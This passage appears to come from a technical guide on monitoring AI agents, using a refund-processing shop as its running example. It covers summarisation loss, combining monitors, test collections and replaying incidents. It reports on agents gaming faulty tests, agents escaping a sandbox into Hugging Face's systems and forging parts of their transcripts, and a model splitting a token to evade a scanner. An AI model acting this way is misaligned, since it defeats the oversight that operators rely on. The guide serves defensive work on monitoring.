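The summariser should also record why it kept each event. *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (2026) notes that sampling systems usually discard this reason, and suggests storing it with the record. Without it, a monitor that finds three suspicious refunds among 500 events kept from 10,000 can't estimate how many there were in total. A random sample would suggest about 60, but if a rule kept every suspicious refund, there were only three.

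### Measuring what survives

One way to test a summary is to see which questions a reader can answer from it. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) has models write summaries of increasing length, and another model then answers questions using only each summary. Comparing the share of wrong answers at each length shows how much a longer summary would help. The test can fail to detect that a summary omits rare events if few questions ask about them. If only one question in 100 concerns new bank accounts, a summary that never mentions them can still score 99%.

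*OmitEHR* (2026) looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records by making two separate decisions, which a general question about missing information would combine. It estimates whether each sentence of the record belongs in the summary, then checks whether the summary includes it. It learns to make the first decision from clinicians' past summaries. The shop could use its reviewers' old reports in the same way, but a new kind of fault would not appear in them.

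Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test for one chosen fact by changing it in the source. Let X be the original record, X′ the same record with that fact changed, and S the summary. A language model calculates ℓ(S | X), the average log-probability of the summary's tokens given the record, and the test measures the difference:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

For example, the shop could change "account added today" to "account added in 2021". If the summary mentions the new account, it fits the changed record less well, so Δ should be large. If it doesn't, Δ should be close to zero.

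On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with the chosen fact and one without, this method reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 when it averaged over several changes. The best method that only compared texts reached 0.64. But rewording that kept the meaning also changed the score. When Karkehabadi and colleagues used a single change and subtracted the effect of rewording, AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62.

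This test also requires someone to choose the fact in advance, so that the shop can plant the event and search for it. For example, the shop could invent 100 refunds, each to a new bank account, and add one to the records of each of 100 different hours. It would do this in a test copy of its systems so that no money moves. If all 100 refunds were in the same hour, they would no longer be rare. Each refund should have a normal-looking order number that the testers keep on a private list, since a model would probably detect a line marked "TEST".

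The shop then runs each hour through the whole process, including sampling and grouping, and searches for the order numbers after every stage. A person should read the summaries where the search finds nothing, because a summary may describe the refund without giving its number. If sampling and grouping keep all 100 planted events, but the first summary keeps 60 and the second keeps 30, the shop knows that the summaries are losing them. With 100 events, the 60% survival rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The agent's real faults may survive less often than the planted ones if the summariser ignores the same details as the agent, so the shop should repeat the test with faults its accountant has found.

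## Choosing and combining monitors

Once the records are good enough to reveal a fault, the shop has to choose what will read them. It has six kinds of monitor to choose from, and each shares something different with the agent:

| Monitor | What it shares with the agent | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model in a fresh context | All of its training | Faults the model doesn't regard as faults, such as the lamp refund |
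| A sibling from the same family | Much of its training | Many of the same faults, and hard cases if the sibling is smaller |
| Another developer's model | Some public training data | Cases that are hard for every model |
| A classifier on the agent's activations | The agent's internal state | Mistakes the agent believes to be correct |
| Fixed rules | Nothing, if a person wrote them | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
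| A person | Very little | Small errors in long traces |

All six may also rely on the same records as the agent. If the warehouse system wrongly marks a lamp as returned, any of them can approve the refund.

### The case for the agent's own family

A strong monitor from the same model family as the agent can catch nearly all faults of a kind that the model would recognise. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks that included a test no correct solution could pass, so any pass meant the model had cheated. The models cheated 55 times, each time by making the program fit the faulty test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then read the records as a judge and caught all 55, including 47 that it had produced itself. A set of fixed rules caught 27. The judge and the rules each flagged 5 of 202 honest runs.

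These cheats were easy for the model to recognise. When Ghosh asked the agents for final reports, they admitted in all 55 that they had given the test special treatment. In the lamp case, the agent would report just as openly that it had paid a refund within the 30 days, and a monitor running the same model would agree. The wrong answers in *Verification Mirage* were closer to the lamp case, and every model accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors.

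A monitor also has an easier job than the agent, even if both use the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can focus on one claim, look up evidence the agent never used, and follow checks that people wrote after earlier failures. The shop should run the monitor in a fresh conversation, because Khullar and colleagues found that models judge an action more leniently inside the conversation that produced it. The benefit varies with the task. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that reviewing in a fresh session was clearly better than reviewing twice in the original session, but not clearly better than reviewing once there.

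A monitor from another developer is worth using only if it is good enough at finding errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Given the same instructions, Claude in a fresh session found an average of 27% of the errors per review. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another developer, found 24%, and the larger GPT-5.4 found 40%. GPT-5.4 also raised more false alarms, and it was not significantly better than Claude on a score that combines missed errors and false alarms. Claude did best on code, while the outside models did best on the tutorials.

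If the shop can run only one monitor, it should therefore choose the model that misses the fewest of the agent's real faults, which may well be the same model the agent runs on.

### Classifiers, rules and people

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A small classifier trained on them, often called a probe, can sometimes detect when an agent says something false despite having the correct information. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, about half of which contained a known falsehood, then tested them on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's.

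After each step, the software added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the classifier's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Once the agent had started on the hidden task, "No" was a lie and should have scored higher. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best classifier flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after that point than did Kimi K3, an outside language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The classifier also beat the agent's own model used as a monitor, and it cost far less to run.

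Hollinsworth and colleagues note that these classifiers can be only as accurate as the model's own beliefs. If the agent believes the lamp refund was in time, it isn't lying when it denies a mistake. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise wrong answers whether or not the model believed them, and these caught many repeated errors on exam-style questions. A shop could train one on its own faults, but it would need labelled examples and access to the model's activations. Companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have that access.

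False alarms are another problem, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that monitors based on internal states beat simple measures such as run length, but most of these monitors' alarms were false when failures were rare. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs a person should read first.

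Simple classifiers that look only at words can serve the same purpose. In Advani's customer-service tests, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best language-model judge when people could review the same number of runs.

Fixed rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, and a rule that subtracts two dates avoids the risk of a model misreading the refund policy. Fixed rules share the agent's blind spots only if the agent's model writes them. Cao and colleagues found that the checks Codex wrote into its own program for adjusting server capacity missed 64% of failures, while a general monitor missed none, though the test included only 25 failures. Rules written by people have gaps too. Those in Ghosh's study checked for values copied from the tests, so they missed cheats that used a trivial value such as zero.

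People can do things that no other monitor in the table can, such as phoning the warehouse, but they don't reliably find faults by reading a trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident in its work while missing defects that produced no error message. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a detailed log of an agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

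### Choosing a second monitor

The shop's current monitor runs on the agent's model and misses 65 of the 200 daily faults. Suppose the shop can afford one more and tries two candidates on the same 200 known faults. A sibling of the agent's model misses 65, and another developer's model misses 90. The outside model looks worse, but the shop needs to know how many of the current monitor's 65 misses each candidate would miss too:

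| Second monitor | Misses on its own | Faults that both monitors miss | Faults that at least one catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | 65 | 52 | 148 |
| Outside model | 90 | 36 | 164 |

The sibling adds 13 catches to the current monitor's 135, and the outside model adds 29. The outside model is therefore the better one to add, even though the sibling is stronger on its own and would be the better replacement.

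The outside model's misses are still not independent of the current monitor's. It misses 45% of all faults, so if the misses were independent, it would miss about 29 of the 65 faults the current monitor missed. It misses 36 instead, because some requests are hard for both models.

The shop could not have learned any of this from the two miss rates alone, because a monitor that misses 65 faults and another that misses 90 could have anywhere from 0 to 65 misses in common. To count the shared misses, the shop has to run every candidate on the same faults and keep each verdict. The similarity scores described earlier can suggest which models to try, but they don't replace this count.

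Song published counts of this kind. In one pair of reviews, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 57%. Two reviews by Claude together found only 64, or 43%.

Part of this gain came from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. The mixed pair that found 57% was also one of the better pairings, and others found as little as 45%. Claude had planted the errors itself, so they may not resemble the mistakes it makes unprompted. The experiment supports adding a capable outside model, but it can't show how much of the gain came from using a different model rather than a better one.

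### Requiring one alarm or two

A second monitor brings its own false alarms. Suppose each of the three models flags 1% of clean runs, or 998 a day. The current monitor has 600 of these false alarms in common with the sibling and 200 in common with the outside model. The shop can alert a reviewer when either monitor objects, or only when both do:

| Rule | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision |
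|---|---|---|---|
| Current monitor alone | 135 | 998 | 12% |
| Either it or the sibling | 148 | 1,396 | 10% |
| Either it or the outside model | 164 | 1,796 | 8% |
| Both it and the sibling | 122 | 600 | 17% |
| Both it and the outside model | 81 | 200 | 29% |

The less two monitors overlap in the faults they catch, the more faults they catch together if one alarm is enough, and the more they miss if both alarms are required. With the outside model, requiring both alarms removes four-fifths of the false alarms but lets 119 faults through, more than either monitor misses alone.

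The shop can use both rules. It could hold a payment automatically when both monitors flag it, since few of those holds would annoy an honest customer, and ask a person to review it when only one does.

Acting on either alarm means 827 more alerts a day than the current monitor raises, or about 69 more hours of review. Before adding the second monitor, the shop should lower the current monitor's threshold until it raises the same number of alerts, and see how many more faults it catches. If it catches at least 29 more, the second monitor isn't needed.

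The shop could also run the outside model only where the current monitor is weak. In the earlier table of easy and hard requests, 60.5 of the 65 missed faults were in the 10,000 hard requests. If the outside model read only those requests and its error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 27 of the 29 extra faults and raise about 80 extra false alarms instead of 798. Hard requests probably cause more false alarms than that, but the reduction would still be large. This works only if the shop can tell in advance which requests are hard, and it might have misjudged the lamp refund, which looked easy.

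### Larger panels and averaged scores

If two monitors are better than one, nine might seem better still. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

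effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving better judges more weight barely helped. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree.

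This is consistent with the gain from a second monitor in the refund example. The outside model's 29 extra catches are the cases in which it alone objects, and a majority vote would overrule it each time. A shop that wants to keep those catches shouldn't use a majority vote.

Averaging scores is a compromise, since a strong objection from one model still affects the combined score. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested this approach with 16 models. An AI editor inserted faults into real coding sessions, producing 2,904 traces with exposed passwords, leaked personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions or other security problems. Each model was told which kind of fault to look for and rated its severity from 1 to 10.

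GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 used the scale differently. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, which changed live data. The reference score was 8, and GPT-5.5 gave it 7 while Opus 4.8 gave it 5. In another session, the agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7 again and Opus 4.8 gave it 3. With an alert threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would have caught the real problem and raised a false alarm, while Opus 4.8 would have missed the problem and raised no false alarm. A team that changes its monitor therefore has to set the threshold again.

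Opus 4.8 ranked sessions by severity better than any other single model and cost $0.42 per session. Sonnet 5 did nearly as well for $0.19, and Gemini 3 Flash was the best cheap option at $0.04. Extra reasoning helped the small models but made little difference to the strongest ones, perhaps because the instructions already required a detailed justification.

Averaging scores from different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, because repetition removes random variation but not a model's tendency to score too high or too low. Two cheap models often beat one expensive model. The best combinations always mixed developers, because models from the same developer tended to misjudge the same sessions. The correlation between their errors reached 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 among GPT models, though Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. For the widest coverage, Apollo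 Research recommends averaging Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which costs $0.89 per session.

The rank correlation with the reference scores rose only from 0.90 for the best single model to 0.92 for the best three, and even this is an upper limit, because Apollo Research chose and scored the combinations on the same data. At $0.89 per run, reading all 100,000 of the shop's runs would cost $89,000 a day, while 200 wrong refunds of $40 cost $8,000. Refund traces are shorter than coding sessions and so cheaper to read, but the shop would probably still reserve the three models for large refunds.

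The study is also partly circular because language models produced the reference scores. Apollo Research names this as the main weakness. The models were told which fault the editor had inserted, and staff agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked by hand. But if all the models underrate some kind of harm, the reference scores will underrate it too, and a monitor with the same weakness will look accurate. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the prices and rankings will become outdated sooner than the advice to mix developers.

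Averaging can also hide a problem that only one model catches. If one model rates a refund 9 and two rate it 2, the average is 4.3. The shop can avoid this by having a person review any run where the scores differ widely.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Different models can still all rely on the same false record. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied monitors that must approve a payment before an agent can make it. The supplier's invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's website each held the correct account and amount. Four small open-weight models each read one of these sources at a time, making twelve monitors. The tests included deliberate attempts to mislead the monitors.

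Zanolini borrowed a way of describing failures from distributed computing, where engineers list the sets of machines that may fail together instead of assuming a failure rate for each. A monitor can fail in two directions, so there are two lists. Call A any set of monitors that may all wrongly approve the same bad payment, and R any set that may all wrongly block the same good one. An approval rule is safe if it never pays a bad payment, and live if it always pays a good one. If M is the set of all monitors, a rule that is both safe and live exists only if, for every A and R on the lists:

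A ∪ R ≠ M

In words, no A and R may together include every monitor. If they did, the monitors in R could all wrongly block a good payment, leaving only monitors in A to approve it. Those same monitors could wrongly approve a bad payment while the rest correctly block it. The verdicts would be identical, so the rule could not approve the good payment and refuse the bad one.

In the main experiment, when several monitors wrongly approved the same payment, they had almost always read the same source. They had read different sources in only about 0.1% of the bad payments. This suggests a rule of paying only if the monitors that approve have read at least two different sources between them. If all four readers of the invoice approve and the other eight monitors object, the payment is refused, because four approvals based on one invoice count as one. If one reader of the invoice and one reader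 of the website approve while the other ten monitors object, the payment is made. A majority vote would block that payment, even if it was correct and the ten monitors had been misled.

On new data, the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to more accurate monitors, blocked 7.4%. Both let through about 0.1% of bad payments. A simple majority vote blocked 57% of correct payments. These rates include payments on which someone was trying to mislead the monitors, so they would be lower on an ordinary day.

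Zanolini had pre-registered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses and success criteria before collecting the data. One comparison, the worst-case test, failed. In one case, ten of the twelve monitors wrongly blocked correct payments. The other two approved them, and both of these monitors read the invoice. A false invoice could make the same two approve a bad payment, so no rule could handle both situations.

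Adding a thirteenth monitor solved this. It was a rule engine, an ordinary program that compared the payment with the company's record of the supplier. Persuasive text has no effect on such a program, so it kept approving the correct payments, and the approvals again came from two sources. With the rule engine included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best vote-counting rule blocked 5.8%. The pre-registered plan included this remedy, but the results cover only the attacks that Zanolini tried.

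Further tests, which were not pre-registered, used four larger models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2. All four approved bad payments when the record they read was false, so stronger models still needed separate records. But Opus and Astra almost never blocked a correct payment unless their record was false, so for them the two-source rule was no better than requiring two votes out of three. With one reader per source, two votes always come from two sources. Counting sources helps when several monitors share a source and some of them are easily misled into blocking.

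Requiring every source to agree would be too strict. Opus rejected 30% of correct payments when a record looked as if someone had tampered with it. Suppose a rule engine reads one source and approves, while models read the other two and each wrongly refuses 30% of correct payments. If the refusals are independent, a rule that needs two approvals pays 1 − 0.3² = 91% of correct payments, while a rule that needs all three pays 0.7² = 49%.

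In the main experiment, sharing a source predicted which monitors failed together far better than sharing a model family did (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.01, respectively). This is compatible with the evidence on shared blind spots, because comparing an account number with an invoice leaves little room for a shared misunderstanding, far less than applying a refund policy does.

The two-source rule therefore applies only where separate records can settle the facts. The shop could check a purchase date against its order database and the card company's record. A receipt generated from the order database would not count as another source, because any error in the database would also appear on the receipt. Matching records also don't establish that a payment should be made at all, since a second refund for the same kettle might match every record.

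The rule also doesn't help with the lamp, since monitors that count the 30 days from delivery would approve the refund whichever source they read. When the question is whether a customer's description of the damage falls under the policy, there may be no second record to consult. The shop then has to rely on monitors that judge differently, and on a person when those monitors disagree.

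## Testing the monitor on known faults

The shop compared its monitors on 200 known faults. To build such a collection, it first has to establish which runs were faulty without using a language model. It then gathers mistakes its own agent made and adds clean runs that look similar. It sets the alert threshold on one part of the collection, then measures the monitor on another. Finally, it follows each fault until a person sees it or it gets lost at a step in between.

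### Establishing which runs were faulty

| Source of ground truth | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Whether code written by an agent does what the tests require | Requirements nobody wrote a test for |
| Payments matched with the bank's ledger | Wrong accounts, wrong amounts and double payments | Correctly executed refunds that the shop didn't owe |
| The database after the run | Changes to the wrong order or customer | Errors that were in the database beforehand |
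| Recorded incidents | Serious faults that really happened | Faults nobody noticed |
| Human investigation | Whether the policy allowed what the agent did | Whatever the investigators had no record of or no time to read |

Each source reveals some faults more readily than others. Customers complain about refunds that are too small but rarely about refunds that are too large, so a collection built from complaints would contain few overpayments. The shop needs several sources, and it should record which one each fault came from.

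The monitor's own alerts are a poor source of test faults. The shop's current monitor catches 135 of the 200 daily faults. If the shop tests it on those 135 plus 20 missed faults revealed by complaints, the monitor will score 135 / 155 = 87%, although it catches only 67.5% of real faults.

Even a human investigation may depend on AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research reconstructed the events in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse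 the evidence, even though METR described its AI helpers as "often unreliable".

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. So if the shop's accountant uses a model to search long traces, they should read the passages that decide each case themselves and compare them with records the agent can't change.

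### Collecting the agent's own mistakes

Only one run in 500 is faulty, so an accountant who checked randomly chosen runs would have to read about 50,000 to find 100 faults. At five minutes each, this would take more than 4,000 hours.

A cheaper method is to decide the right outcome for a limited number of past requests and have the agent handle them again in a test copy of the shop's systems. A program then compares the resulting database with the right outcome. For example, the accountant could decide the outcomes of 2,000 easy and 2,000 hard requests in about 330 hours. The shop runs every request five times because the agent's choices are partly random and it can make different mistakes each time. At the failure rates given earlier, 0.1% and 1.1%, this produces about 10 faults on easy requests and 110 on hard ones.

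This collection contains too many hard cases. The monitor misses 5% of faults on easy requests and 55% on hard ones, so it would miss about 61 of these 120 faults, or 51%. In production, only 55% of faults fall on hard requests. The shop therefore has to weight the two miss rates by their real shares:

0.55 × 55% + 0.45 × 5% = 32.5%

Repeated runs of the same request also add less information than runs of different requests. If the 110 hard faults come from 40 requests, the result is less certain than if each fault came from a different request.

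Real incidents can supply faults that nobody would have thought to invent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not covered. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from sending a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, which kept the scanner from detecting the whole token. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a test that showed a monitor one action at a time would not reproduce the fault.

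OpenAI paused the model and turned such incidents into new tests. It found that improvement on these tests was followed by safer behaviour in real use, which is some evidence that the tests resembled real use. The shop can build its collection the same way, keeping the full record of each run and marking the first step at which a careful reader could have recognised the fault.

Some dangerous faults may never have happened at the shop, so the testers have to plant them. It is better to do this by changing the situation before the agent starts than by editing a finished trace. For instance, the testers can move the purchase date past the 30-day limit in the test copy and let the agent process the request. If the agent pays the refund, the fault is real and every part of the trace is consistent with it. If the testers instead change a $40 refund to $400 in a finished trace, the agent's closing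 note will still mention $40, and the monitor may catch the contradiction without working out what the shop owed.

The monitor should read these runs in the conversation format used in production, because self-attribution bias can disappear when someone else's work replaces the agent's own.

### Pairing each fault with a clean run

A monitor that flags most faulty runs may flag anything unusual. To check for this, the shop pairs each faulty run with one that is as similar as possible, except that the agent did nothing wrong.

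In the lamp case, the customer asked for a refund 34 days after the purchase. In the clean twin, the customer bought the lamp five days later, so the request came 29 days after the purchase. The delivery date, the price and the messages stay the same. A monitor that counts the days from delivery passes both cases, and one that treats late requests as suspicious may flag both. Only a monitor that applies the rule correctly will flag the first and pass the second.

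Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built 1,505 pairs of this kind to test language models as monitors. The pairs cover three types of misbehaviour, and each type needed its own source of ground truth:

| Type of misbehaviour | Pairs | How the researchers obtained the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking safety or permission rules | 586 | People's earlier choices between two answers to a harmful request, and matched secure and insecure programs |
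| Following a misleading hint or bias | 481 | Questions with known answers, asked with and without the hint |
| Exploiting a loophole to appear successful | 438 | Independent agreement between two experts |

For the second type, the researchers kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and gave the hinted wrong answer with it. This excludes cases the model would have got wrong anyway. The shop could use the same method by sending its agent a refund request twice, once with the sentence "your colleague has already approved this" added. If the agent pays the refund only when the sentence is included, the shop has a real fault and a matching correct response from the same agent.

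Labels of the first type are less certain. People who preferred one answer to another didn't necessarily think that the other broke a rule.

The researchers tested 22 models as monitors. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had low miss rates but moderately higher false-alarm rates. Grok 4 Fast raised very few false alarms. Without the clean twins, the test would not have measured false alarms, and the monitors that flagged the most would have looked best.

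The researchers also used the twins to test a common instruction, which tells monitors to quote evidence for each accusation. Monitors given this instruction missed fewer safety violations but flagged many more innocent answers. The instruction helped little when a hint had misled the model. Monitors then missed many cases and raised few false alarms with or without it, perhaps because a hint's influence is spread through the reasoning rather than evident in any single sentence.

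Most of these monitors were cheap models from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best monitors of late 2026. Half of the benchmark's cases are faulty, compared with one in 500 at the shop, so a monitor's precision would be much lower at the shop than on the benchmark.

### When a model writes or labels the test

As the lamp example showed, a test written by a model similar to the agent has the agent's blind spot. Using such a model to label real runs is worse, because the test can then reject a better monitor.

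Suppose that the labelling model marks all 50 of the daily lamp refunds as clean. The current monitor misses those 50 and 15 of the other 150 faults. A candidate monitor would miss only 10 of the lamp refunds and 20 of the others:

| | Current monitor | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True miss rate | 65 / 200 = 32.5% | 30 / 200 = 15% |
| Miss rate according to the model's labels | 15 / 150 = 10% | 20 / 150 = 13% |
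| Correct alerts that the labels count as false alarms | 0 | 40 |

The candidate misses fewer than half as many faults but scores worse on both measures. A team using this test to choose a monitor would keep the one that agrees with the labelling model.

A shop can still use a model to vary the customers' wording or invent their stories, but the way each test case was built should determine the correct verdict. If a program sets the purchase date to 34 days before the request, the refund breaks the rule regardless of any model's output.

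Models can also approve a flawed test. For the first version of the leak tests described earlier, Xu wrote 40 pairs of replies by hand. In each pair, one reply contained the customer's value and the other contained somebody else's. Read alone, a reply should not have revealed whose value it contained. Two leading language models independently checked the set and approved all 40 pairs.

Xu then compared the values within each pair. In 28 pairs, one value was clearly larger, later or of a higher grade than the other, and in 25 of these it belonged to the other person. If either value had been equally likely to be the larger one, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be:

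2 × (1 + 28 + 378 + 3,276) / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.000027

The numbers in brackets are how many ways there are to choose 0, 1, 2 or 3 exceptions from 28 pairs, and the 2 accounts for a bias in either direction. This calculation, called a sign test, showed that a monitor could beat chance by flagging large values, without using any information about the customer.

Repairing the pairs overturned three of Xu's findings. One model that had seemed impossible to help reached 79%. Reasoning had appeared to make monitors worse, but on the repaired pairs it made them better. Monitors that had scored 90% when they could see the customer's stored value now scored 68.2%, because they had been using the size of the values as a clue instead of the stored value.

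The bias was hard to see in any single pair, since both values were plausible. Xu had also missed it while writing the pairs by hand, so another human reader might not have caught it either. Counting across the whole set revealed it. The repaired version assigns the values at random, which removes any such pattern. A program also checks the rest of the text for accidental clues, and in one extension of the test it found two filler phrases that contained possible answers.

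The shop can run the same check on its pairs. If the faulty twin has the longer trace in 18 of 20 pairs, a monitor could score well by flagging long traces. A split this uneven has a probability of about 0.0004 by chance. The testers should also compare refund amounts, numbers of tool calls and times of day. If they compare 20 features, about one will look biased at the usual 5% level by chance, so they should check a weak result on new pairs before redesigning anything.

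### Setting the threshold on separate data

Twins are difficult by design, so the monitor will probably flag them more often than ordinary clean runs. To choose a threshold, the shop needs the false-alarm rate on ordinary runs, which it can estimate from a random sample of recent runs. In a sample of 10,000, about 20 will be faulty, and at the current threshold the monitor will flag roughly 113 runs, 13 or 14 of them correctly. The accountant has to read only those 113 to learn that the false-alarm rate is about 1%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points.

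After choosing the threshold, the shop measures the miss rate on faults it has not yet used, because reusing the old ones would make the monitor look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the monitor's instructions on the same 100 faults, and each has a true catch rate of 70%. If their results varied independently, the best version would be expected to score about 79% by chance, and the team would wrongly announce an improvement.

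When the shop divides its collection, it should keep both twins of a pair in the same part, along with all repeated runs of the same request. Otherwise the final test will contain near-copies of cases the team has already studied.

It should also hold back at least one whole kind of fault. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on examples of misbehaviour and tested it on each type. After training on code that broke safety rules, its miss rate for that type fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of only 3%. But it missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model had exploited a loophole. Even after training on the full set of 153,581 examples, it missed 70% of the loophole cases in one test, up from 49% before any training.

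The same danger exists when a team improves a monitor's instructions instead of training it, although a larger model may transfer what it learns more easily. If the shop lists every fault in its collection in the instructions, it can't tell from a high score on those faults how the monitor handles a new kind. Faults that the team never saw while writing the instructions give a fairer estimate.

### Following a fault to a person

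The monitor's verdict is often only the first step. The system OpenAI described in October 2026 has three more automated layers between its activation probes and the human response: a language model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

If four steps in a chain each pass on 95% of the real faults they receive, about 81% reach a person, but a test that ends at the first alert would still show 95%. The shop should send its test cases through the real queue, including every later filter, and record where any are lost. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted or when a test is under way, because they would read more carefully. The shop also needs to record when each alert arrives, since an alert is of little use after the bank has paid a thief.

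OpenAI tested its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The system flagged 79.6% of the recorded incidents as urgent and 91.4% for misalignment review. OpenAI also compared three models in the monitor's role, which flagged 20.4%, 63.4% and 79.6%. If all these percentages come from one set of incidents, the smallest set that fits them is 93. The intervals below rest on that number:

| Result on recorded incidents | Share | Incidents out of 93 | 95% confidence interval |
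|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for misalignment review | 91.4% | 85 | 84–96% |
| Flagged as urgent, best monitor model | 79.6% | 74 | 70–87% |
| Second monitor model | 63.4% | 59 | 53–73% |
| Third monitor model | 20.4% | 19 | 13–30% |

The intervals assume that the incidents are independent. If many of them came from the same few episodes, the true uncertainty is larger.

Assuming the urgent cases are among those flagged for review, the monitor flagged 11 incidents without marking them urgent and did not flag eight others. The 11 matter more if the agent can do damage quickly or if reviewers are slow to read the ordinary queue.

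The difference between the three models is far too large to be due to chance, but OpenAI's caveat about the prompts means that the models alone may not explain it. Prompts refined for one model can work badly for another. To compare models fairly, a company should put similar effort into refining the prompts for each, using data that it keeps out of the final test.

A high score on recorded incidents also depends on how the incidents came to be recorded. In OpenAI's earlier test, the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported and, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, further incidents as well. Over five months, it read tens of millions of internal coding sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by staff deliberately testing it. No real session triggered the highest severity level.

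The refund shop's numbers illustrate GovAI's objection that employees may notice only the obvious cases. Suppose that 80 of its 200 faults are obvious and that the monitor catches all of those plus 55 of the 120 subtle ones. If staff notice ten faults, all obvious, the monitor's catch rate on those ten is 100%, but its catch rate across all 200 is 67.5%.

The comparison can expose a bad monitor, since one that misses what employees can see needs repair, but it can't establish that a monitor is good. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said it couldn't yet measure with confidence how much its monitor missed in varied real traffic, and that it needed more targeted tests to do so. The later tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks partly meet that need. The recorded incidents still can't include anything that both the monitors and the staff missed, so the shop also has to review some runs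 that nobody flagged.

### Replaying an incident

A company can replay an incident by giving the monitor the old records to read, or by putting the agent back in the same situation and letting it act again.

Old records are certain to contain the faults, so the shop can run the monitor on them and measure how early the first alert would have come. The records after that alert are less informative, because a timely response would have changed what the agent did next.

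Letting the agent act again tests the whole system, including whether it can stop the agent. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and added the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. However, OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same wrong action, because of randomness and because the recreated situations aren't exact.

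The shop should therefore calculate the catch rate only from runs in which the agent fails again. Suppose it repeats 50 requests on which the agent once failed, and the agent fails again on 30 of them. If the monitor catches 24 of those failures, its catch rate is 24 / 30 = 80%. Counting the 20 correct runs as successes would raise the rate to 44 / 50 = 88%, even though those runs contained no failure for the monitor to catch.

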